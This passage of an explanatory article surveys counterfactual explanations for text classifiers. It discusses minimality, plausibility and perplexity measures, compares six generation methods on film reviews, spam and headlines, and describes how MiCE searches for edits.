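# Plausibility of counterfactual explanations for text models: why small edits can look implausible and large rewrites can be hard to follow

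## What a counterfactual explanation of a text model is, and what "minimal" and "plausible" mean

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for a message. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and their internal numbers do not show a reader why a text got its label. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the text, shown beside the original, that the model labels differently. The reader compares the two to infer what affected the label.

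Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, took the idea from philosophy and applied it to automated decisions. The usual example is a refused loan. In Freiesleben's (2020) version, from *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the bank's system would have accepted the applicant if she had earned 5,000 euros more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. Each field on a loan form has its own meaning, so changing a number in one field leaves the rest of the form readable, whereas one wrong word in a text can ruin the whole sentence.

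Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, give an example of how a minimal edit can be implausible. A classifier labels the review "John loved the film" positive. One counterfactual explanation is "John hated the film", which the classifier labels negative, so the reader concludes that the prediction depended on the verb. "John not the film" also changes only one word and may flip the prediction, but nobody would write it.

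Suppose that both edits flip the prediction. Then both have *validity*, which means that the altered text changes what the model predicts. They also have the same *minimality*, which is how little the altered text differs from the original. They differ in *fluency*, which is whether a text reads as grammatical, natural language, regardless of what it says. *Plausibility* is stricter than fluency, because it requires that a reader would accept the text as something a person might write in that setting. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) gives an example in which the program changes "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" to "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining". The grammar is fine, but few reviewers would praise a film and dismiss it in the same sentence.

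*Faithfulness* is a separate property. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's prediction, and a flip is only partial evidence of that. It shows that swapping this verb in this sentence was enough to change the prediction, but not that the model treats the verb the same way in other reviews. Papers define the term differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean the share of edits that flip the prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical reasoning, distinguishes faithful explanations from valid counterfactuals. It defines a faithful explanation as one that cites facts supporting the model's current answer, and a valid counterfactual as one that identifies a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate.

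### The nearest text that changes the prediction

Write x for the original text, f for the classifier and d(x, x′) for some distance between two texts. The counterfactual is the solution of this problem:

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The counterfactual is the text nearest to the original among all texts for which the model makes a different prediction. If there are more than two labels, the user can choose which one the new text should receive. Gilo and Markovitch also set a threshold for the model's confidence in the new label. In practice, many programs follow Wachter and colleagues and, instead of strictly requiring the desired prediction, minimize the distance plus λ times a penalty for missing it. If λ is too small, the program may return a text that is very close to the original but doesn't change the prediction. Programs also can't check every possible text, and Kalyvas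 and colleagues note that their small edits are not provably the smallest.

A counterfactual should be the nearest text that flips the prediction, because every unnecessary change can mislead readers about what caused the flip. "Mary hated the film" flips the prediction, but it changes both the name and the verb, so the reader cannot tell whether the name had any effect. Freiesleben makes this point with the loan example. If the alternative application also changes the applicant's gender, gender will look like a cause of the new decision even when the model ignores it.

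### Adversarial examples

Researchers in computer security solve nearly the same problem for a different purpose. They look for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a classifier's prediction without changing the true label. If a classifier's prediction switched to negative for "John adored the film", that sentence would be an adversarial example, because any human would still call it positive. "John hated the film" would not be one, because the true label changed too, so the new prediction is correct.

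Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different kinds of object. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), argue that the two are formally equivalent, since both are the closest input that the network classifies differently. Verma and colleagues, in their review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), reply that the aims differ. An attacker often wants an input far beyond the decision boundary, the line between inputs that receive different predictions, and rarely cares whether that input is realistic.

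Freiesleben has the better argument. Even a classifier that is always right has counterfactuals, because one can still find the nearest text to which it gives another label, but it has no adversarial examples, since those require it to make a mistake. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same class, whatever anyone's aims are. The argument is less help with a real, fallible model, because telling the two apart then takes a human judgment of the true label, which the search program doesn't have.

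"John not the film" fits neither description well. It has no agreed true label for the model to get wrong, and Freiesleben allows for inputs of this kind. He also explains why a search tends to find them, at least for images. The training data cover a tiny part of an enormous space of possible inputs, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies in a part the model hasn't learned to handle. The same reasoning seems to apply to text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10¹⁶ four-word strings, and hardly any of them are sentences.

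### The price of plausibility

The obvious remedy is to restrict the search. Wachter and colleagues warned that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the starting point. Gilo and Markovitch include the restriction in their definition for text, which says that a counterfactual must belong to the same domain as the original, such as film reviews.

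The restriction has a cost, and a short argument shows why. Let F be the set of all texts that flip the prediction, and P the set of plausible texts. The free search picks the nearest member of F. The restricted search picks the nearest text that belongs to both F and P. Every text available to the restricted search was also available to the free one, so the restricted search can never find anything closer. The price of plausibility is the gap between the two results:

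price = (distance to the nearest plausible flip) − (distance to the nearest flip of any kind) ≥ 0

Plausibility requires no extra edits when the nearest flip is already natural text. This is true of the four-word review if "hated" flips the prediction, because "John hated the film" takes one edit, the fewest any flip can take. Now suppose that a badly trained classifier's prediction depends only on whether the review contains "not". "John not the film" still flips it with one edit. If the nearest natural review that flips it is "John did not love the film", which takes three edits, plausibility requires two extra edits. A stricter standard of plausibility shrinks P, so it can increase the number of extra edits or leave it unchanged, but never reduce it.

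Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, make this argument for tables of numbers, where the restriction is that the altered record must have a probability above zero in the real data. They show that, given a perfect generative model of the data, the restricted counterfactual requires less than twice as much change as the unrestricted one. They expect a larger gap with the imperfect models that people train. No such limit is guaranteed for word edits. One reason to accept the larger changes is that, in the same study, the data-supported counterfactuals more often remained valid when a different model replaced the one they were meant to explain.

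The inequality compares the best possible answers, which real programs do not always find. On single-sentence film reviews, Gilo and Markovitch's search changed words amounting to 8.5% of the original length on average, against 56% for Polyjuice, an earlier sentence editor. This difference has more to do with effort and purpose than with plausibility, since both programs are designed to produce natural text. The search could make up to 2,000 calls to language models per text, while Polyjuice supplied ten candidates, and only the search was minimising that distance. Other programs delete or mask words, or search latent space, the space of number vectors in which a neural network represents texts.

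### Measuring the properties

Validity is the easiest property to measure. The *flip rate* is the fraction of altered texts that change the model's prediction. A program that returned every text unchanged would score perfectly on minimality and lose no fluency, but its flip rate would be zero, so the other measures mean little without this one.

For minimality, most studies start from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. They then correct for length, though not all in the same way. Gilo and Markovitch divide by the length of the original. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so that a high score means a close text. Counted in words, the edits of "John loved the film" come out like this:

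| Altered text | Edits | Edits ÷ original length | 1 − edits ÷ longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| John hated the film | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| John not the film | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mary hated the film | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| John did not love the film | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The readable edit and the unreadable one get identical scores. The last two rows have the same score under one formula but different scores under the other, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

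*Embedding similarity* measures how close two texts are in meaning. A neural network, the encoder, turns each text into a vector of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Both *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for revising edits step by step, and *Macro* (2026), which deals with several languages, use this score to measure minimality. However, a paraphrase can score high while changing nearly every word, leaving the reader to work out which change mattered.

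For fluency the usual stand-in is *perplexity*, a language model's average surprise at a text. The model gives each word a probability in light of the words before it, and perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(word i | earlier words) )

A broken phrase raises perplexity much less in a long text than in a short one. Suppose that each word of "John hated the film" has probability 1/10, so the perplexity is 10. If "not" replaces "hated" and has probability 1/10,000, while the other words stay at 1/10, the perplexity rises to about 56. If the same unlikely word appears in a forty-word review whose other words all have probability 1/10, the perplexity is only about 12.

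Text length also affects which candidates pass a filter. Gilo and Markovitch discard any candidate whose language-model loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, is more than 1.5 times that of the original. With the invented numbers above, the four-word sentence has a ratio of 1.75 and fails, while the forty-word review has a ratio of 1.075 and passes.

Human ratings are the more direct test of plausibility, but studies ask raters different questions. Gilo and Markovitch had three people score 50 film reviews and their 50 counterfactuals from 1 (not a movie review) to 5 (a movie review). The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only fifty pairs the study could easily have missed a modest real drop. Yang and colleagues asked five finance experts to rate explanations of a classifier that predicts whether a rumoured merger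 will go through. On plausibility, their method averaged 4.35 out of 5, against 2.00 for HotFlip, a technique for building adversarial examples. The experts judged plausibility mainly by grammar and comprehension, so the scale was closer to a measure of fluency. The gap was smaller when they rated whether the explanation made sense, with averages of 4.00 and 3.15.

### Two meanings of "plausible"

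Psychologists and philosophers use "plausible" in two ways, and much of the confusion about good counterfactuals comes from mixing them.

One meaning is closeness to what actually happened. This goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who used possible worlds to analyse statements such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". In his account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, one world is closer than another if it resembles the actual world more. The match statement is true if the match lights in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, and those worlds contain oxygen. Which resemblances count depends on context. In an example from Quine, cited in the encyclopedia's entry on *Counterfactuals* (2019), if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his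 brutality, or catapults if it is about his weapons. Lewis himself considered similarity the weak point of his theory, and Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* challenges any appeal to the "most similar" world. Counting changed words is at best a rough measure of closeness in Lewis's sense.

Lewis used closeness to explain when counterfactuals are true, and later work tested whether it is also related to how plausible people find them. In *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) had 44 people recall events from their own lives, imagine them going better or worse, and rate the results. Plausibility correlated with similarity to the real event at about 0.41 for both better and worse versions, but with ease of imagining at only 0.22 for the better versions and 0.15 for the worse ones. In *Perceived similarity of imagined possible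 worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) confirmed the link between similarity and plausibility in seven studies with 6,405 participants. They also found that people tend to judge a counterfactual less plausible when they attend to how its world differs from the real one. A display that highlights every changed word draws attention to such differences, though these studies did not test edited texts.

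"Plausible" can also mean likely, given what one knows. Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility*, give an example in which closeness and likelihood lead to different answers. John's drive to work usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, and today it took 40. If it had taken less than 40, how long would it have taken? Closeness suggests 39 minutes, while likelihood suggests 25. So an alternative isn't probable just because it deviates little from reality, contrary to the reasoning in the review *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*.

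People seem to strike a compromise that takes causes into account. Quillien and colleagues analysed answers from 207 participants, each of whom had learned one of three versions of a story about a fictional animal. In one version, an enzyme in the animal's blood makes it eat either very few or very many berries. When participants who had learned this version were told that the animal had eaten one berry and asked how many it would have eaten had it eaten more, their answers leaned towards both extremes. They had apparently inferred that the enzyme was present and assumed it would still be present in the counterfactual. Had they gone by numerical closeness alone, they would have favoured only low numbers. The pattern was weaker or absent in the other two versions, where the enzyme had no influence on eating.

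In text, the two meanings can lead to different edits. Yang and colleagues' program changed "billion" to "million" in a report that Vivendi was in early talks to sell a 10% stake in Universal Music Group for roughly 3 billion euros, and the prediction flipped. The edit is very close to the original, since it changes one word and keeps the grammar intact, but it is absurdly unlikely because nobody who knows the business would believe the price. An editor who cared about likelihood would change something that varies between these reports, such as how far the talks have got, even if that took more words.

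The formula represents both meanings. The distance d measures closeness, and the restriction to P usually represents likelihood, for instance by admitting only records that resemble the training data. What computer scientists call plausible may therefore differ from what users find plausible. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) offers this difference as a possible reason why novices in its experiment learned less from counterfactuals restricted to the training data than from the closest ones. If closeness itself makes a counterfactual seem plausible, choosing a more distant one because it is likelier may lose some of the plausibility that the choice was meant to add.

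### What "trust" refers to

Yang and colleagues open their paper by stating that implausible explanations damage a user's trust. They may be right, but they had experts rate plausibility and reasonableness and did not measure trust.

Trust could be measured as *reported trust*, which people state on a questionnaire, or as *reliance*, which they show by following the system's advice. A person can give a system a low rating and still follow its advice because they have nothing better. Zachary Lipton combines the feeling and the act when he says trust might mean "that we feel comfortable relinquishing control to it", a phrase quoted in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021).

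Whether trust is warranted depends on how well the system performs, which a questionnaire can't measure. On Yang and colleagues' merger data, their best classifier predicted the outcome correctly in 89.4% of test cases, while experts in economics and finance managed 64%. An analyst who abandoned that classifier because of one garbled explanation would be giving up good advice. If the experts had been the more accurate ones, a fluent explanation that persuaded the analyst to follow the classifier would have done harm.

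Testing reliance properly means watching people use a system in the setting it was built for. Madsen and colleagues call this application-grounded evaluation. They report that language model researchers rarely attempt it because it is slow and each result applies to only one application.

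## Masked words and unrelated sentences: six methods compared on the same texts

In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) ran six methods on the same three classification tasks. Afterward, they raised the same concern as Yang and colleagues about implausible explanations and trust, and added that readers may not understand an explanation in which every word has changed. The study first appeared in French as *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire* in the 2023 volume of the journal *Traitement Automatique des Langues*.

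One test text was a line from a film review, "This is one of Polanski's best films". The last column of the table gives each output's edit distance from that line, counted in words.

| Method | Output | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | This is one of MASK MASK MASK | 3 |
| Growing Net | This is one of Polanski's ill films | 1 |
| Growing Language | This is one of Polanski's worst films | 1 |
| Polyjuice | This is one of Polanski's worst movies | 2 |
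| CounterfactualGAN | this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all | 4 |
| xSPELLS | none given | – |

Delaunay and colleagues place the methods on a scale from transparent to opaque, according to how easily a person can follow the search. Transparent methods change words directly. Opaque methods turn the text into a vector, shift the vector, and turn the result back into words:

x′ = decode(encode(x) + ε)

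Here ε is the shift in latent space. Unlike replacing "best" with "worst", adding 0.3 to the fortieth entry of a vector has no meaning that a reader can see.

### Methods that change words

SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), published by David Martens and Foster Provost in 2014, is the oldest of the six methods. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision, starting with the words to which the classifier is most sensitive and removing more until the label flips. In this comparison, MASK marks each removed word. SEDC cannot add words that support the other label, which is probably why it needed three edits where Growing Language needed one. With only "best" masked, the classifier may still have labelled the text positive.

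Delaunay and colleagues built Growing Net and Growing Language themselves, so they were comparing their own programs with other people's. Both programs run the same search:

1. For every word in the text, list possible replacements with the same part of speech.
2. Make 2,000 copies of the text and replace one randomly chosen word in each.
3. Ask the classifier to label all the copies.
4. If no label flips, replace two words in each copy, then three, and so on.

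The search stops at the first round that produces a flip, which keeps the number of changed words low.

The two programs differ in where their replacements come from. Growing Net uses WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. It considers synonyms, antonyms, and broader or narrower terms one step away from the original word. Among the copies that flip the label, it returns the one whose concepts are closest to the original's in WordNet's hierarchy. It does not check which sense of a word the writer meant. In a spam message about winning a "DVD player", it replaced the phrase with "videodisc musician". "Ill films" probably arose in a similar way, since "best" is also a form of "well", which has "ill" as one of its opposites.

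Growing Language looks for replacements among words with similar vectors. It starts with a similarity threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the whole search fails, it lowers the threshold by 0.02 and tries again, down to 0.4. Of the edited texts that flip the prediction, it returns the one with the fewest changed words. Words with similar vectors can include opposites, such as "best" and "worst", because programs that learn vectors from context place words that appear in similar sentences close together.

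### Polyjuice and its control codes

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, is a version of the language model GPT-2. Its developers trained it further on existing collections of sentences paired with altered versions, according to Madsen and colleagues. The user supplies a sentence and, optionally, a control code that names the kind of change wanted. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight codes, including negation, insertion, deletion and shuffling. The user can also mark where the change should go with the word BLANK, though in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) some of the generated texts still contained such markers, and the researchers had to remove them.

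Polyjuice generates candidates without using the classifier, so users have to run them through it afterwards and discard the many that don't flip the label. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) asked Polyjuice to negate sentences from film reviews. Only 30.4% of the results flipped the classifier's prediction, or 56.2% for sentences of six words or fewer. Sometimes Polyjuice negated a part of the sentence unrelated to the verdict, and sometimes it did not negate anything recognisable, as when it turned "Tailored to entertain!" into "No tails!".

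*TIGTEC* (2023) points out that Polyjuice learns from paired examples, so it is also hard to adapt to tasks that have none.

### Methods that shift a vector

xSPELLS relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks of which one compresses a text into a vector and the other reconstructs a text from it. The program encodes the original, adds random noise to its vector, decodes the result and asks the classifier for a label. *XPROAX* (2021), which presents a successor to xSPELLS, criticises the random sampling because a space with so many dimensions is too large to explore efficiently that way.

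The decoded texts can be very different from the original. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) shows counterfactuals for the Amazon review "excellent sta for beginning french students", including "worst shark move next book ever!" and "an empty direction for christian". The first at least contains an obvious negative word, "worst", but the second gives a reader almost nothing to compare with the original.

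*Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) presents CounterfactualGAN. An encoder based on the language model BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. A generator network shifts these vectors towards the desired label, and a decoder turns them back into text. The generator trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell shifted vectors from those of real texts and to predict the classifier's labels. After training, CounterfactualGAN generates several candidates and returns the one whose label from the real classifier is closest to the requested one.

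### Why a small step can change many words

A small shift in the vector can replace many words, because the vector varies continuously while each word either changes or stays the same. Suppose that at each of seven positions, the decoder's most likely word has a probability of 0.26 and the second most likely has 0.25. A tiny shift that swaps these probabilities replaces all seven words. One shift can affect every position because the vector represents the whole sentence. If the decoder generates words in order, an early change also alters the probabilities of later words.

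*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) attributes part of xSPELLS's weakness to entanglement, meaning that one coordinate of the vector mixes several features of the text. The program may therefore be unable to change the vector to make a review more negative without also changing the review's subject.

In CounterfactualGAN, four design choices may help to explain the Polanski output:

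- The discriminator judges vectors and never sees the decoded sentence, so a set of vectors can pass as realistic and still decode into nonsense.
- The decoder scores the words for each position separately. It does not check whether "kingdom" can follow "shot".
- Training penalises a failure to get back to the original after shifting the text to the new label and back again. It does not directly penalise distance between the original and the counterfactual, which is only the halfway point of that trip.
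- The final selection among candidates depends on the label alone, with no test of fluency.

The method can still produce sensible edits despite these choices. When Robeer and colleagues ran it on "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music", one candidate ended in "terrible music" and changed little else. They had tuned the settings separately for every combination of dataset and classifier, with thirty trials each. Delaunay and colleagues trained the method on their own datasets but used the default settings, so it may be capable of better results than the Polanski output.

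### The design of the comparison

The three tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, spam text messages from legitimate ones, and fabricated headlines from real ones. The texts were short, with averages between 12 and 21 words. For each task the researchers trained three classifiers:

- a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a simple neural network
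- a classifier based on DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT

On held-out texts, accuracy ranged from 67% for the random forest on reviews to 100% for all three classifiers on spam. Each method was then used to explain each classifier's predictions for 100 test texts.

Delaunay and colleagues excluded Yang and colleagues' word-editing program because it depends on word lists from economics. They also excluded MiCE, a word-editing method that fills masked gaps with fluent text, because it needs too much computing. Both aim at small edits that read naturally, so the comparison lacks the methods most likely to produce them. The most capable text generator it tested is GPT-2, from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of what current language models would write.

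The flip rates varied widely. Each range below covers the three classifiers.

| Method | Headlines | Spam | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 82–100% | 42–56% | 92–98% |
| Growing Net | 80–90% | 29–84% | 90–98% |
| Growing Language | 77–84% | 17–61% | 92% |
| Polyjuice | 21–26% | 14–17% | 29–33% |
| xSPELLS | 68–78% | 91–98% | 76–91% |
| CounterfactualGAN | 9–18% | 3–14% | 48–50% |

The study's main finding is that the simple word-editing methods did at least as well as the opaque ones on headlines and reviews. The opaque methods were not consistently faster either. Growing Net averaged between 1 and 11 seconds per text, and xSPELLS between 16 and 219. CounterfactualGAN took only about a second per text, but it first needed more than an hour of training for each dataset.

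Delaunay and colleagues measured distance using both edit distance and the similarity of sentence vectors. Growing Net did well on both measures. xSPELLS made the largest changes. Polyjuice's changes varied widely, with some counterfactuals close to the original and others far from it. SEDC had to move further from the original as the classifier became more complex.

These comparisons are less even than they look, because Polyjuice's distances come only from texts on which it succeeded. The researchers ran it on test texts until it had produced 100 flips, which takes about 700 attempts at a flip rate of 14%. CounterfactualGAN's distances probably have a similar problem. It flipped so few headlines and spam messages that its averages there must rest on a handful of texts, unless they include failed attempts.

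Researchers also disagree about whether a large distance is a fault. Robeer and colleagues also measured distance in meaning, which they called *perceptibility*, and counted a higher score as better as long as the counterfactual was not completely unrelated. They reasoned that a reader has to notice the change to learn from it. CounterfactualGAN had the highest score in eight of their nine tests, but such scores would have counted against it in the later comparison.

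### The best perplexity score went to CounterfactualGAN

Delaunay and colleagues measured plausibility automatically, using a GPT model's perplexity scaled by the highest value in the set. They acknowledge that researchers usually ask people to judge plausibility. CounterfactualGAN scored best, SEDC and Polyjuice scored worst, and the other three methods fell in between.

SEDC's ranking is unsurprising because its output includes "MASK MASK MASK", which people would not write. The other two results are hard to reconcile with the printed examples. The method that wrote "shot kingdom intelligence's all" came first, while the one that wrote "Polanski's worst movies" came near the bottom. The French version, *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire*, adds significance tests, which found no reliable difference between xSPELLS and the two Growing methods, even though xSPELLS had rewritten a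 spam message to begin "you were your each re not supposed and collect".

Judging by the flip rates, the averages may cover different texts. The perplexity score also doesn't account for how odd the original was. The spam message about the DVD player ends in "aPS1.50 SP:Tyrone", a string to which any language model would assign a low probability. Growing Net left that string in place, whereas a program that writes a new message removes it. The score can therefore penalise a method for making small edits. Comparing each counterfactual with its original, as Gilo and Markovitch do in their filter, would remove some of this bias.

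CounterfactualGAN could conceivably deserve its first place. Robeer and colleagues showed pairs of counterfactuals to 196 native English speakers, who judged its text more natural than SEDC's in 63% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. However, those outputs came from the tuned version. Somebody would have to read the untuned version's outputs to tell whether they were usually better than the Polanski sentence, because perplexity cannot show this.

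### When the smallest edit is also the most natural

Changing "best" to "worst" takes one edit and gives a sentence that a critic could have written, so no extra edits are needed to make it plausible, as with "John hated the film". SEDC makes three edits and still doesn't produce a readable sentence.

This example is favourable because the verdict depends on one word, that word has a common opposite that fits in the same place, and the classifier responds to it much as a person would. When one of these conditions fails, it is harder to make an edit that is both small and plausible.

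The evidence in the spam message is spread across a quiz, a prize, a brand and a number to text. SEDC masked eleven words before the label flipped, and Growing Language replaced ten, producing "Rest a technical Dr Laptop player". Delaunay and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this task to special characters and the informal language of text messages. The number of separate cues is probably another reason, because a word-by-word method must remove enough of them to change the label. xSPELLS flipped more than 90% of the spam messages, perhaps because it discards the whole message, including most of its cues. However, its output doesn't show which cue mattered.

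One headline in the study was "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall". Growing Language changed "Political" to "Hilarious", and Growing Net changed "Apply" to "hold". Each one-word edit was enough to change the classifier's prediction, although neither gives a plausible headline or bears on whether the story is true. The classifier does not reason as people do, and it had presumably picked up a wording pattern from the training headlines. An explanation that exposes such a pattern is likely to look strange, and replacing it with a more natural edit could hide what the classifier is doing.

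The remaining condition concerns the method. "Worst" was available all along, but SEDC has no way to write it.

### The conjecture about trust

In their closing discussion, Delaunay and colleagues suggest that people may fail to understand a counterfactual that changes every word, and may find one made by masking implausible. They add that this "could hamper the goal of explanations as a means to elicit trust", though it is unclear whether "this" refers to both problems or only to the masking. The experiments don't test any of these claims. The study had no participants, and the researchers measured distance, perplexity, flip rate and running time, all of which a computer can calculate. The French version has a separate limitations section, which mentions other tasks, other languages, the need for outside resources and further criteria, but not the absence of users.

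The conjecture is that readers will find the rewritten text hard to follow, or the masked text implausible, and will trust the classifier less as a result. Either part could be wrong. The first is likely to hold for outputs as bad as "shot kingdom intelligence's all", but the second is more doubtful. Readers might blame the explanation program, which is separate from the classifier, or they might ignore an explanation they cannot understand and judge the classifier by its record. And if an odd explanation exposes a real weakness in the classifier, as the headline edits may do, a loss of trust would be justified.

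### Masked text is unfamiliar to the classifier too

Masking would still be a problem even if readers didn't mind it, because a classifier learns from ordinary text, and its response to a text full of gaps may have little to do with what it learned.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A classifier has learned to label single words as positive or negative. To find out how much a word matters, a program replaces it with a mask and compares the two predictions. The program therefore compares every word with the same prediction, the one for a mask alone. The training data contained no masks, so that prediction depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers with which training began. The explanation partly reflects these accidents, although people expect it to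 reflect what the model learned from data.

Masks may still be among the less harmful ways of removing a word. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared how much accuracy fell under five ways of removing them. It fell least with masking and with a related technique that makes the network ignore the removed words. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than masking did. Surprisingly, letting a language model fill the gaps and averaging over the results was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This does not prove that natural text is less familiar to a classifier than masks, because the filled-in words can change the correct label. If the language model fills the gap in "one of Polanski's ___ films" with "worst", a classifier that switches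 to negative is right, but the experiment would count this as an error.

Their remedy was to train classifiers on masked copies of the texts alongside the originals. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. This requires retraining the classifier, so it doesn't help a user who wants an explanation from a model already in use.

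Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try instead to keep the text natural. They start from LIME, a popular method that repeatedly deletes random words and estimates from the changed predictions how much each word matters. Deletion leaves fragments such as "movie bad", and they consider the classifier's predictions for these unreliable. In their version, a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fills the gaps and must leave all the other words unchanged.

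Mihaila and colleagues tested their method on 150 sentences in which people had marked the important words. The score was the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random ranking gives 0.5. On film reviews their method scored 0.681, 34% higher than LIME. A rival method that lets a language model paraphrase the whole sentence scored 0.439, below chance. They attribute the low score to the paraphrases changing grammar, tone and vocabulary together, so that nobody can tell which change moved the prediction. Delaunay and colleagues make the same complaint about large rewrites. A weakness of the test is that the words people consider important may not be the ones the classifier used.

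How much unfamiliarity affected SEDC's results probably depends on the classifier. The random forest and the multilayer perceptron use weighted word counts, which normally leave out words outside the training vocabulary, so masking a word amounts to deleting it. The DistilBERT classifier takes the whole sequence of words as input, so three masks in a row can affect its prediction.

### Implausible edits that are informative

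Zhou and colleagues question whether counterfactuals need to be similar or plausible. They think researchers want both properties because they make an explanation easier to understand, but that they sometimes make it harder to understand.

Zhou and colleagues give one example of a classifier trained on text without spelling mistakes, which often makes errors on text that contains them. A counterfactual must contain typos to reveal this weakness. They consider such a counterfactual implausible but useful, provided that readers understand the typos are deliberate. They specify random typos, presumably because these show that typos in general cause errors, whereas one carefully chosen misspelling would show only that the classifier has some weakness.

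The example is evidence against defining plausibility as resemblance to the training data. Customers do write "resturant" in reviews, so the edit is plausible in the sense used here, even though it doesn't resemble that data. A method that searches only texts similar to the training data would never find it, and the user would not learn of the weakness until customers began misspelling words.

Their other case concerns similarity. A classifier labels a sentence positive if it has at least ten words and negative otherwise. Any counterfactual for a three-word sentence must add at least seven words, so it will score poorly on closeness however good the explanation is. This is an objection to comparing methods by average distance without accounting for how much change the classifier requires. It is not an objection to choosing the nearest flip, because the ten-word sentence is the nearest flip.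 Zhou and colleagues add that showing even longer sentences would help the reader grasp the rule, and that does count against choosing the nearest.

The same reasoning can be used to defend SEDC. "This is one of MASK MASK MASK" doesn't read like anything a critic would write, but it shows clearly that the classifier's prediction changes without the three masked words. Whether readers take it that way depends on how the program presents it. Showing the original sentence with "Polanski's best films" crossed out would give them the same information, and they wouldn't have to judge a row of masks as writing.

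## Replacing masked words with fluent text: MiCE, and how to read an explanation with many edits

SEDC masks words until the prediction flips, leaving gaps in the text. MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing) also masks words, but a language model then fills the gaps with text that fits another label. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) wanted the edits to be small because people usually explain an event by citing only a few of its causes. They also wanted the edits to be fluent, so that a flip would not merely reflect unfamiliar input, as it can with masks.

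MiCE's edits are contrastive because each one explains why the model chose one answer instead of a particular alternative. For example, suppose a model answers "the drawer" to the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" Deleting "not" would explain why it did not answer "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" would explain why it did not answer "in the laundry hamper".

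### How the search works

MiCE ranks words by their *gradient*, which measures how much the classifier's score for a label would change if the word's vector changed slightly. Computing gradients requires access to the classifier's internal numbers. Madsen and colleagues note that this ties MiCE more closely to the model it explains than Polyjuice is, since Polyjuice needs the classifier only to filter finished sentences.

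The program that fills the gaps, called the editor, is T5, a language model originally trained largely to restore missing stretches of text. Ross and colleagues train it further on texts from the task. They mask the 20% to 55% of words in each text that have the largest gradients, put the label in front, and have T5 restore the missing words. T5 learns from this which words tend to fill such gaps under each label.

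To explain a prediction, MiCE then does the following:

1. It writes the target label in front of the text. In the experiments this was the classifier's second choice.
2. It masks a share of the words, again those with the largest gradients.
3. The editor writes 15 versions of the missing text, and the classifier labels each one.
4. If a version gets the target label, MiCE tries a smaller share. If none does, it tries a larger one.

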